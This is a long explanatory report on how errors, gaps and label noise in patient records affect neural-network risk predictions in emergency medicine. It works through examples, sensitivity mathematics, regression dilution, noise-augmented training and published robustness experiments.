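# Noisy patient data, neural network predictions and the role of the clinician

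## Noise in patient data and how it reaches a prediction

A neural network is a computer program that learns to make predictions from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In medicine, it learns from the records of past patients to predict, for example, how likely a new patient is to have a heart attack or to need intensive care by the next day. Those records contain errors and gaps because staff mistype values, instruments drift out of calibration, blood samples get lost, and some measurements are never recorded. Researchers have long held that neural networks can predict well despite these problems. When they fail, the usual safeguard is a clinician who examines the patient as well as the prediction and can overrule it. However, clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

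### From the bedside to a risk score

An imaginary patient, a woman of 62, arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. A nurse measures her heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature, and types a line about her complaint. Another member of staff draws blood, and a third attaches electrodes to her chest and limbs to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. An hour and a half after she arrives, a neural network uses all of this information to produce a numerical prediction.

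Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024), in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*, trained a neural network on the hospital records of 71,098 patients. It uses a ten-second ECG and 470 other values from the first 90 minutes to predict 15 kinds of deterioration, including cardiac arrest, admission to intensive care and death. They left out the typed complaint because free text varies so much that it would make testing in other hospitals harder. Other developers keep it. For example, the network in *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a language model to turn the complaint into a list of numbers, which it combines with the vital signs.

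Errors can enter at each of these steps. A hurried nurse may record a normal temperature without taking it. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* lists two errors with blood samples. The blood may come from the wrong patient, or it may pick up an additive from another collection tube that falsely lowers the calcium result. An electrode may be on the wrong limb. In the typed line, a missing "no" makes an absent symptom appear present.

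Software catches some of these errors. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues deleted impossible values, such as negative readings of a quantity that cannot fall below zero. They filled each gap with the median of the training patients and added a marker showing that the value was filled in. Such a check would remove a heart rate of 800 but miss a false potassium of 6.5, because some patients really have a potassium that high.

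Suppose the only error in the 62-year-old woman's record is her temperature, which is 38.4 °C but is recorded as 36.0 °C. The network predicts a 31% risk that she will deteriorate within a day. The department's rule is to call a senior doctor at 40%, so nobody calls one.

### What the network computes

Before a network makes a prediction, software puts its inputs on a common scale. In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) prepared data for a fairly simple network that detects COVID-19 from emergency patients' vital signs and blood tests. They replaced missing values with the median, then rescaled each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

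The network consists of layers of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before. The last unit instead converts its total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the woman of 62, z is −0.8, which gives a score of 0.31. If her true temperature would have raised z by 0.9, to 0.1, the score would have been 0.52, well over the threshold for calling the doctor. No one could tell from the score of 0.31 alone that the recorded temperature was wrong.

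Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The software computes a score for a past patient and compares it with the recorded outcome to calculate a penalty. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that outcome. If the record shows that the patient deteriorated, a score of 0.31 gives a penalty of 1.17, while a score of 0.90 gives only 0.11. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process many times over thousands of patients. Yang and colleagues trained on 22,737 emergency attendances, used another 7,579 to check progress and set the threshold, and kept 7,580 from the same hospital trust for testing. Because the penalty always depends on the recorded outcome, a wrong diagnosis in the record shifts the weights in the wrong direction.

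### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

A score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 will deteriorate. With the threshold at 0.40, the network flags 8 of these 10, so its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 80%. It clears 81 of the other 90, so its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 90%. But 9 of its 17 alarms are false, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would have caught the woman with the wrong temperature, and in this group it might catch 9 of the 10 but double the false alarms to 18.

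Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the threshold mostly report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher score in five of these pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

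The AUC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If predictions are well calibrated, about 10 of 50 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will deteriorate. Suppose a fault in the data halves all five scores in the example above. The ranking does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.83. But the highest score is now 0.45, so a threshold of 0.50 that used to flag one sick patient flags nobody. A study that reports only the AUC can miss this kind of fault.

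Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.91 for deterioration and 0.83 for 1,428 discharge diagnoses. Their test patients came from the same database as their training patients, so both figures already reflect the effect of the errors that database usually contains. They don't measure how performance would change if the errors were different.

### Kinds of noise

Input noise is random or systematic error in the patient data given to a model. Random error varies independently from one measurement to the next and averages out over many measurements. For example, a blood pressure reading may be 4 points too high now and 3 points too low ten minutes later. Systematic error shifts many measurements in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

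The false 36.0 °C is a common systematic error. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) examined 4.4 million complete sets of vital signs from Oxford's hospitals and found far too many temperatures of exactly 36.0 °C. In an estimated 11.3% of all temperature entries, 36.0 °C had replaced the true value, probably because nobody had taken the temperature. This estimate is inferred from the shape of the distribution, not from repeat measurements, but the excess appeared in all four hospitals. The estimated true average was 36.6 °C, so most of the affected readings are too low and fevers go unrecorded. The error was more frequent in older patients, in men, and after a normal previous set of readings. Rounding did less damage, with about 2% of blood pressures rounded to the nearest ten. Some 22% of breathing rates showed a preference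 for even numbers, which results when staff count breaths for half a minute and double the count.

Missing data are values that the model is designed to use but does not receive. Of the five million sets that Jackson and colleagues began with, 9.4% had no temperature and 6.5% no oxygen saturation, and gaps were more common near the start of an admission. Device errors can also cause gaps. In *Pre-analytical error for three point of care venous blood testing platforms*, one make of bedside blood analyser returned an error code instead of a result in 168 of 1,829 uses.

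Gaps between charted measurements are harder to spot than an empty field. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared what nurses charted at Stanford with what the bedside monitors stored over 25,751 visits. Nurses charted vital signs a median of four times per visit. When a monitor showed a new abnormality, the chart later recorded it in 29% of cases for a slow heart rate, 26% for low blood pressure, 16% for a fast heart rate and 13% for low oxygen. Some of those episodes may have been brief or caused by a loose sensor. Still, a network that reads the chart receives the last charted value, which may be normal and an hour old, with no blank field to mark as missing.

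Label noise differs from other noise because it affects the recorded diagnoses or outcomes that a model learns to predict. Yang and colleagues took their COVID-19 labels from PCR tests, which detected an estimated 80% to 90% of infections at various times in the pandemic, so 10 to 20 of every 100 infected patients tested would be labelled "negative". Disease registries can be worse, even in Denmark, whose registries have a reputation as some of the best in the world. *Erroneous data* (Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that 12% of the people in the Danish diabetes registry did not have diabetes and that 36% of the diagnoses in a Danish registry of congenital heart disease were misclassified.

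Kristiansen and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the training data from errors in a particular patient's input, which discussions of "bad data" tend to conflate. A model trained on a large dataset with scattered random errors can still perform well on average. But if one patient's input is wrong, the prediction is based on data that don't describe that patient, however good the training was. In Denmark the error is also likely to recur, because staff correct a record by adding a later note and leave the original entry in place.

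Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, is distinct from noise because it can occur when every value is correct. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language processing in emergency departments, reports that researchers usually test triage models on notes completed after triage, or on records that already include information from later in the visit. That information does not exist yet at triage, so the published accuracy is too high. Errors can also occur without a shift. If every thermometer in a hospital reads half a degree low, both in the training years and afterwards, a network trained there has weights that fit the low readings. Its predictions become less accurate when the hospital buys accurate thermometers, because the new readings no longer match the training data.

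### Eight meanings of "robust"

In this report, robustness means how little a model's predictions or accuracy change when its inputs are disturbed in a stated way. The medical literature uses the word much more loosely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 studies of the robustness of medical models and sorted their uses of the word into eight concepts.

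| Concept | An example from the studies |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Blur, rotation or random noise in an image |
| Missing data | One input absent for every patient |
| Label noise | Experts who disagree about the diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | 11% of patients died and 89% survived |
| Feature extraction and selection | Image measurements that vary with the contrast setting |
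| Model specification and learning | Different settings for the training procedure |
| External data and domain shift | Another scanner, age group or type of admission |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate changes to a note or scan that alter the prediction |

Only the top three rows of the table concern noise in the sense used in this section. A developer who retrains a model with different settings and gets the same accuracy can, by accepted usage, call the model robust, but this test doesn't show how the model handles mistyped blood pressures. Balendran and colleagues also left out papers whose use of "robust" was too vague to classify, so actual usage is looser than the table suggests.

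Because many studies covered several models or types of data, the review counts 526 combinations. Input perturbations were the most frequent concern, accounting for 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data was the least frequent, with 15 (3%). Work on label noise concentrated on images, while work on missing data concentrated on clinical records. These shares show how often researchers had studied each problem by March 2023, when the search took place, and do not measure which problem harms patients most.

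### How often records are wrong

The best-known figure for errors in medical notes comes from a patient survey reported in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020). Bell, Delbanco and colleagues invited 136,815 patients of three US health systems to take part, and 29,656 replied. The error figures are based on 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year and who answered whether they had ever found a mistake, not counting spelling and typing errors. Of these, 4,830 (21.1%) had found one, and 2,043 (9% of the 22,889) called the worst mistake serious. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe all 136,815 invited patients as having checked their notes.

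The very serious mistakes most often concerned a diagnosis, followed by the medical history and then medications or allergies. One patient found a drug dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another had been advised to end a pregnancy because a sac measured 25 mm on the scan, when the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. In 23 of the 356 descriptions that the researchers could classify, the note contained another patient's information.

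The 21% is based on mistakes as patients perceived them, with no check against the facts. It may be too high if people with a grievance were keener to reply, or too low because patients overlook errors and cannot recognise many of them. The rate was 10% among people who had read one note and 27% among those who had read four or more, so it describes patients and cannot be used as an error rate per note. A smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, found a similar share, 79 of 445 (18%).

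Laboratory error rates look far lower at first. An Indian hospital found errors in 1,144 of the 162,974 samples it received in 2019, or 0.7%, according to *Evaluation of pre-analytical errors using six sigma metrics*. Clotted samples and samples with burst blood cells made up more than half of these errors. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics* reports a rate of 12.44% at an Ethiopian blood laboratory. Most of that gap probably comes from what each study counted as an error, because the Ethiopian study included incomplete request forms, and all 12,402 forms lacked the patient's clinical history. Plebani (2002) had already complained in *Errors in laboratory medicine* that such studies differ widely. Such studies consistently find, however, that most errors happen before the sample reaches the analyser, and these errors can leave a result that looks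 ordinary. *When Numbers Lie* reports a case in which a falsely low haemoglobin result, caused by faulty blood collection, led doctors to treat a patient for nonexistent severe anaemia.

Even if only 1% of values are wrong, and the errors are independent, a patient with 40 inputs has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one wrong value.

### The chest-pain networks

William Baxt, an emergency physician, developed the forty-input networks that did much to establish the belief that neural networks tolerate noise. In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (1990), Baxt trained a network on the records of half of 356 patients with chest pain and tested it on the other half. The network identified 92% of the heart attacks and 96% of the patients without one.

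Baxt and Skora (1996) then tested the network on new patients in *Prospective validation of artificial neural network trained to identify acute myocardial infarction*. They asked emergency physicians to judge 1,070 people with chest pain and gave the network the findings that the same physicians had recorded. The network had a sensitivity and specificity of 96.0% each, compared with 73.3% and 81.1% for the physicians. Only about 75 of the patients (7%) had had a heart attack, of whom the network missed about 3 and the physicians about 20. The result is impressive but rests on few cases. The study also compared how well the network and the physicians weighed the same findings, and does not show what happens when those findings are wrong.

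In *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002) described neural networks as able to stay accurate when some inputs are missing. They made this claim when stating the study's objective, before reporting any results. Their network then found 121 of 128 heart attacks at a specificity of 95.9%, although patients were missing 5% of their inputs on average, and some were missing up to 35%. *A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002) used the same 2,204 patients for the wider diagnosis of cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle. Sensitivity was 88.1% and specificity 86.2%, with missing data for 5% of all inputs and 41% of the cardiac markers, the blood tests for heart damage.

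The network had trained on the same registry, with the same sort of gaps, so the result is weaker evidence of tolerance than the 41% makes it look. The researchers used a jackknife procedure, which holds back a small part of the data, trains on the rest, tests on the part held back and then repeats with another part. Training therefore fitted the weights to data in which cardiac markers were often missing, so they rely more on the ECG and the patient's history. The 88.1% can't be used to predict how a network would perform if a hospital trained it on complete records and then lost two-fifths of its marker results.

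The missing values may even have helped the network, because doctors tend to order a cardiac marker when they suspect a heart problem, so a missing result can be a sign that a physician thought the patient was at low risk. Whether the network could use this clue depends on how the researchers coded the missing values. An average over 2,204 patients can also hide differences between them, since an input does not count equally for everyone. Baxt (1994) found that some clinical findings affected an earlier network's diagnosis quite differently depending on the patient's other values.

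Missing values are easier for software to handle than wrong ones. Software can recognise an empty field, fill it with something harmless and mark it. But a marker result that belongs to the patient in the next bed looks like any other number, and the network gives it the same weight as a correct one. To measure how such errors affect predictions, a researcher has to take good records, corrupt them by a known amount and run both versions through the same network. The accuracy figures from 1990 to 2002 do not come from such a test.

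## Why a network absorbs some errors and not others

An error in a patient's data changes a prediction only to the extent that the network's output responds to the incorrect input. For small errors, we can use basic calculus to find the size of that response and predict, without an experiment, which errors the network will tolerate.

### Slope and curvature

Suppose a network has d inputs, all on the common scale with a standard deviation of 1. Each input contains an independent random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 0.3, a typical error is about a third as large as the typical difference between a patient and the average. Call the network's output f, the true inputs x and the errors ε. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives:

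f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope for input i, the change in the output per unit change in that input while the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each input changes.

The slopes determine how much the output scatters. Each error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the term with the slopes averages to zero. Because the errors are independent, the variances of their contributions add up, and the term's standard deviation is σ × √(g₁² + g₂² + … ). The square root is the length of the gradient, so the output varies by about σ times that length. A network with gentle slopes around a patient gives nearly the same output even when the data are slightly wrong.

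The curvature shifts the average output by half of σ² times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries), because products of two different errors average to zero while the square of each error averages to σ². Where the function curves upward, an error in one direction raises the output more than the opposite error lowers it, so noise raises the average.

The slopes differ between patients. A unit in the network passes on zero whenever its total is negative, so if the total is well below zero, the unit still passes on zero after a small error. Between the points where units switch on or off, the network's score before conversion to a probability is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, attribute the flat start of measured robustness curves to this local linearity. Larger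 errors switch units on and off, and the slopes at the true values then no longer predict the response.

### Twenty-five small weights or one large one

Two simplified models show what the length of the gradient means for a patient. Both compute the log-odds score z as a weighted sum. Model A gives a weight of 0.2 to each of 25 inputs, and model B gives a weight of 5 to one input and ignores the rest. The weights add up to 5 in both models.

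The 62-year-old woman whose fever went unrecorded would have had a z of 0.1 if her true temperature had been recorded. The department's 40% threshold for calling a senior doctor corresponds to a z of −0.4, so her true score is 0.5 above the threshold. Suppose both models give her a z of 0.1 when every input is correct, and that each input then has an independent error of 0.3 added to it.

In model A the gradient has a length of √(25 × 0.2²) = 1, so z varies by 0.3. In model B the length is 5 and z varies by 1.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, noise pushes the woman below the threshold about 5% of the time in A and 37% of the time in B. The errors in A partly cancel because a heart rate recorded too high may accompany a sodium recorded too low, while B relies on only one input and has no other errors to offset it.

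This protection depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a single fault shifts all 25 inputs by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score. For example, intravenous fluid may have diluted the blood sample, or the software may have rescaled the inputs with the wrong averages. Model A's score then falls by 25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.5, as much as the typical error in B. The woman's predicted risk drops from 52% to 20%, so nobody calls the doctor.

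Even a weak correlation between the errors removes much of the benefit. If every pair of errors in A has a correlation of 0.1, z varies by 0.55 instead of 0.3. Spreading the same total weight over hundreds more inputs would not bring this variation below 0.47, because the shared part of the errors never cancels.

The table gives the chance that noise pushes a patient below the threshold, for different distances of the true score above it.

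| Distance above threshold | Model A, independent errors | Model A, errors correlated at 0.1 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 1.0 | under 0.1% | 4% | 25% |
| 2.0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% |

In every column, noise affects patients near the threshold most. An average over all patients can hide this, since most may be far enough from the threshold that noise doesn't change their decision. Doctors would also most want the model's help with the borderline patients.

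The curvature term is zero for z in both models because z is a weighted sum. It matters once the software converts z into a probability p, when the trace becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the squared length of the gradient of z. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, noise of 0.3 raises the average prediction to 10.3% in model A. In model B the formula gives 18%, but the exact average is 17%, because the expansion is accurate only for small changes. Above a risk of 50%, the curve bends the other way and noise lowers the average prediction.

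For larger errors, simulation is safer than the formula. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) reports that laboratories have no single framework for calculating uncertainty when they use machine learning. For nonlinear models, it suggests Monte Carlo simulation, in which software adds random errors to many copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each copy and records the spread of the predictions.

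Many errors in patient records are large. A temperature recorded as 36.0 °C instead of 38.4 °C could be wrong by three standard deviations. In model A, that error alone moves z by 0.6, enough to take the woman below the threshold even though the other 24 inputs are correct. Spreading the weight protects less against one large error than against many small independent ones.

### Random noise and the worst case

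Independent errors of 0.3 on 25 inputs have a combined length of about √(25 × 0.3²) = 1.5, measured as a straight-line distance in 25 dimensions. The shared shift of 0.3 has the same length, but it moves model A's score by 1.5, which is √25 = 5 times the 0.3 that the independent errors typically cause.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this relation is general. If the boundary between two decisions is not too curved, a disturbance in a random direction must, with high probability, be about √d times as large as the smallest disturbance that changes the model's decision to have the same effect. This is because the smallest disturbance points straight at the boundary. A random disturbance in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to that path, so only about 1/√d of its length moves the patient's data toward the boundary.

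The factor is about 6 for a record with 40 inputs, like those Baxt's networks used, and 1,000 for an image with a million pixels. A scan therefore benefits far more from this effect than a row of vital signs. Even a large factor does not make a model safe if the boundary is very close. The factor is 5 in both A and B, but the woman is 0.5 from the boundary in A and only 0.1 in B.

Fawzi and colleagues' estimates closely matched their test results on image networks, which suggests that the boundaries of those networks are fairly flat. They also analysed a mixed case, in which a limited set of directions is chosen at random and the disturbance is the worst one within that set. If the set has 1% as many dimensions as the data, a disturbance only 10 times as large as the smallest harmful one is enough to cause an error, however many dimensions the data have. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform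 ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to errors in only a few inputs, to rounding and to correlated noise.

Studies of worst-case disturbances usually assume an attacker who computes the most harmful direction. Hospital faults are rarely that precise, but their directions are not random either. In model A all the weights are equal, so the shared shift is the most harmful disturbance of its size, and a diluted blood sample could produce something close to it by accident.

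### How noisy records change the weights

The errors so far affected a finished model. Errors in the records of past patients also change what the model learns. For a model with one input and a straight-line relationship, the effect has an exact formula, known as regression dilution:

learned slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

The reliability of a measurement is V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values between people and E is the variance of the random errors. Random error spreads the readings out without changing the outcomes, so the same difference in outcome extends over a wider range of readings, and the fitted line is flatter.

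*Reflection on modern methods* (Morgan, Cook and colleagues, 2019) estimated reliability from about 20,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who returned for a second visit about four years after the first. It found that researchers would have to multiply the learned slope for a single reading of systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) by 1.55 to recover the true slope. The reliability is therefore 1/1.55, or about 0.65, so a true slope of 1.0 appears as about 0.65. For body mass index, the multiplier was only 1.08.

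Averaging two blood pressure readings from the same visit reduced the factor only to 1.50, when independent errors would have brought it down to about 1.28. Much of what counts as error here must therefore be common to both readings, such as the effect of a volunteer's nerves that day. Some of it is also real change over the four years. The same caution applies to the results in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023). Reliability was 0.93 for body mass index but 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that rises and falls with every infection. A low reliability matters if a model uses one test to predict death over the next decade. It is a much weaker guide to how well the test predicts deterioration by tomorrow, because for that the model needs to know about today's inflammation.

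A researcher who wants to know how strongly blood pressure affects the heart has to correct the flattened slope. But the flatter slope helps prediction as long as future readings are equally noisy. With a reliability of 0.65, a single reading 40 points above average suggests a usual pressure about 26 points above average, and the flatter slope accounts for this by giving the reading less weight.

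The effects of measurement error are harder to predict when a model has several inputs. A noisy input can lose weight to a related input, and Morgan and colleagues warn that some slopes can become larger as a result. *Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition* (2026) adds that an error-free input can also get the wrong weight if it is related to a noisy one, and that the bias is harder to quantify in complex models. No simple factor can correct this bias in a neural network with hundreds of related inputs.

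### Rare yes/no codes

Diagnosis codes have only two values, present or absent, and errors in them do the most damage when the diagnosis is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients, or 1%, have a disease, and 5% of the entries are flipped at random, from present to absent or the reverse. The records still show the disease for 95 of the 100 patients who have it, but they now also show it for 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 16% of the 590 recorded positives are true. For a disease that affects 30% of patients, the same error rate leaves 89% of the recorded positives true.

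A model trained on the corrupted codes learns to give the rare diagnosis little weight. Suppose half the patients with the disease deteriorate, compared with 10% of the others. Only about 16% of the 590 recorded positives deteriorate, because most of them never had the disease. The correct weight for the code is 2.2 in log-odds, but the model learns a weight of about 0.6. It then predicts a 16% risk for a patient who has the disease, instead of 50%.

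Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, ran this kind of test on the records of 6,794 Americans aged 55 and over, half of them with dementia. They grouped diagnosis codes into yes/no blocks and used them to predict dementia. After they flipped 5% of the entries at random, the weight for tuberculosis in a logistic regression fell from 0.826 to 0.047, while another block's weight fell only from 0.745 to 0.638. Rarity probably explains much of the difference, since few older Americans have a record of tuberculosis and random flips add many false positives to those few true ones. The study tested logistic regression and two other standard methods, not neural networks, but a neural network trained on the same data would learn from the same false positives.

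Random flipping does more damage than most real coding errors, however, because no hospital gives one in twenty of its patients a false diagnosis of tuberculosis. When staff forget to enter a code, they create a false negative, which distorts the learned weight far less. If 5 of the 100 true cases lack their code and nobody has a false one, all 95 recorded positives are genuine, though the 5 uncoded patients still get the wrong prediction. An experiment on codes therefore needs to report the direction of the errors as well as the rate.

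### Noise in training and noise that arrives later

If the noise in the data follows the same pattern in use as in training, a model is less accurate than one with perfect data, but its predicted risks can still match the observed frequencies. A flexible network can also learn specific recording errors. In the Oxford records, 36.0 °C was often entered when nobody had taken the patient's temperature, so a network could learn that a reading of exactly 36.0 is less informative about the patient than one of 36.1.

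The model has no such adjustment for noise that appears only after training. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues simulated the difference with logistic regression in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019). They trained each model on 2,000 artificial patients, tested it on another 2,000 and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 432 combinations of errors. About half the patients had the outcome. The table shows their average results for a model with one input when only the amount of random error changed.

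| Random error in use | AUC in training | AUC in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than in training | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Same as in training | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Smaller than in training | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

The calibration slope measures how much the true log-odds rise when the predicted log-odds rise by 1. The ideal slope is 1. At 0.38, the predictions are too extreme, and a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 70%. The added noise produces more very high and very low readings, and the model gives these less reliable readings the same weight as the ones it was trained on.

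The bottom row describes a hospital that improves its measurements. The model ranks patients better than before, but its predictions are now not extreme enough, because it still gives too little weight to readings that have become reliable.

Systematic error has a different effect. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a hospital that replaces its blood glucose monitor with a different make that reads higher by a constant amount. In their simulations, such a shift made the predicted risks too high on average but left the AUC unchanged because every patient's score moved equally. Systematic error also occurred in UK Biobank when more volunteers sat on taller boxes for their second seated height measurement. Rutter and colleagues note that a researcher could easily miss this without comparing the repeat measurements and then reading the study's documents.

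Introducing a model can change the measurements. Luijken and colleagues point out that doctors who know which inputs matter may measure them more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease. For example, they might weigh those patients but rely on self-reported weight for everyone else. In the simulations, errors that differed between patients with and without the outcome worsened calibration in every case tested, even when the AUC improved.

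Developers can estimate some of this damage in advance. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose calculating how a model would perform if its inputs were measured differently in practice. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* illustrates their method with body mass index as a predictor of type 2 diabetes. Developers have to guess which measurement errors will occur, so the calculation cannot cover a fault that nobody has thought of.

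### Adding noise on purpose

If a model handles noise better when similar noise was present in training, developers can add noise to the training data deliberately. Each time the software uses a past patient's record, it adds a new random error to the inputs and leaves the outcome unchanged. The network can no longer fit each patient exactly, because the patient's input values are different each time.

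Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, used a Taylor expansion to work out how noise in the inputs changes the training error. For small noise, the average error equals the ordinary error plus the noise variance times an extra term. This term contains the squared slopes of the network's output and a second part, which multiplies the output's curvature by the gap between prediction and outcome. Bishop showed that the second part can be ignored because, at the best fit, predictions nearly match the average outcome of similar patients, so the gaps cancel. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise while penalizing steep slopes, a method known as Tikhonov regularization.

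*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) gives a shorter derivation, which assumes that the network reproduces every training outcome. A medical network should not do this, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bishop's argument fits medicine better because it only requires the network to match the average outcome for patients with the same record.

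Bishop also derived the term that input noise adds to the logarithmic loss, which networks with yes/no outcomes normally use. If the last unit converts a score z into a probability p, the term is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared slopes of z. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Training with noise therefore flattens z most where the model is least certain, which helps to protect borderline patients from data errors if the decision threshold is near 50%.

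In the two simplified models, the squared slopes of z add up to 1 in A and 25 in B. If all 25 inputs carry the same information, A and B fit the clean data equally well, and adding noise makes training favour A. But if only one input is informative, such as a particular change on the ECG, the weight can't be shared with other inputs, and training with noise shrinks it below 5. The model becomes steadier but less accurate on clean data, because it gives the informative input too little weight.

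A moderate amount of noise in the training data can improve a network's accuracy on new patients, because a network trained on too few patients tends to fit their accidental features, and noise can prevent this. Too much noise obscures real differences between patients. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained two handwritten-digit networks at 24 levels of noise, and they recommend choosing a level that balances robustness with accuracy. The right level for blood tests can't be inferred from the right level for digits, so developers have to find it using data like those the model will be used on.

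The type of noise matters as much as the amount. Training with independent noise leads a model to spread its weight across inputs, but this doesn't reduce the effect of an error that all the inputs share. The weights total 5 in both A and B, so a shared shift of 0.3 moves both scores by 1.5. To prepare a model for a shared fault, developers have to train it with errors that shift the inputs together.

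Independent noise can also create impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is above the systolic. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore restricted the noise to directions in which the data vary, which penalises only the slopes in those directions. On strongly curved artificial surfaces, their networks made better predictions on new data than networks trained with ordinary noise. The tests used geometric shapes such as spheres and a rolled-up sheet, not patient data.

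### What cleaning the data can and cannot recover

A developer might instead try to remove the noise before the data reach the network. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits this, because no processing of a record can increase the information it contains about the patient's condition. If the record shows 36.0 °C for patients with and without a fever, a program that receives only that number cannot tell them apart. Software may infer a fever from a fast heart rate, but that information was already in the record.

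In practice, cleaning still often improves predictions. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) explain why in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* The best possible classifier, which knows the exact probabilities, cannot gain from processing, but a real classifier has to learn from a limited number of examples, and processing can make that learning easier.

They proved this for two groups whose measurements follow bell curves, with a classifier that assigns each new case to the group with the nearer average. Reducing the number of inputs while keeping the direction that separates the groups lowers the error for any finite number of training examples, as long as both groups contribute the same number. With 400 inputs, 100 training patients per group, and group averages two standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 28% on the raw data and 18% after a reduction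 to 40 inputs. With unlimited training data, the error would be 16% either way, and reducing the inputs cannot bring it below that.

Cleaning is more clearly useful when the noise appears only after training. Turgeman and Tirer acknowledge that a filter that makes new data resemble the training data can restore some of the lost accuracy, although they studied the case without such a shift. But the filter can also remove signs of disease. If it replaces a surprising potassium result of 6.5 with a typical value, it corrects an error if the sample was faulty, but hides a dangerous condition if the result was true. If nothing else in the record shows whether the result was true, someone has to take another blood sample.

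## Experiments that corrupt patient records and training labels

To measure the harm from data errors, researchers add errors of a known size to records they treat as correct, then compare the predictions before and after. The measured harm ranges from almost none to severe. Much of that variation comes from how many inputs the researchers disturb and what they count as harm.

### Robustness curves

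In June 2026, Levene and Harris ran such a test on five small networks. One detects heart disease from 28 inputs, and another detects breast cancer from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They measured the error of these two with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). A perfect network scores 0, and one that gives every patient a risk of 50% scores 0.25.

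Their robustness measure, ρ, is an upper bound on the error at a given level of noise:

ρ(σ, α) = the smallest θ for which P(error with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

Here σ is the size of the noise relative to each input's standard deviation, and α is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the bound. With α at 0.05, the error stays within the bound in 95% of noisy runs. They estimated the bound by Monte Carlo simulation, adding new random noise to the whole test set in each run, and raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They added noise only to numeric inputs, because changing a patient's recorded sex, for example, would make the record describe a different person.

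Dividing the bound by the network's error on clean data gives the height of the robustness curve, which starts at about 1. An S-shaped formula called the Gompertz function fitted all the curves closely:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

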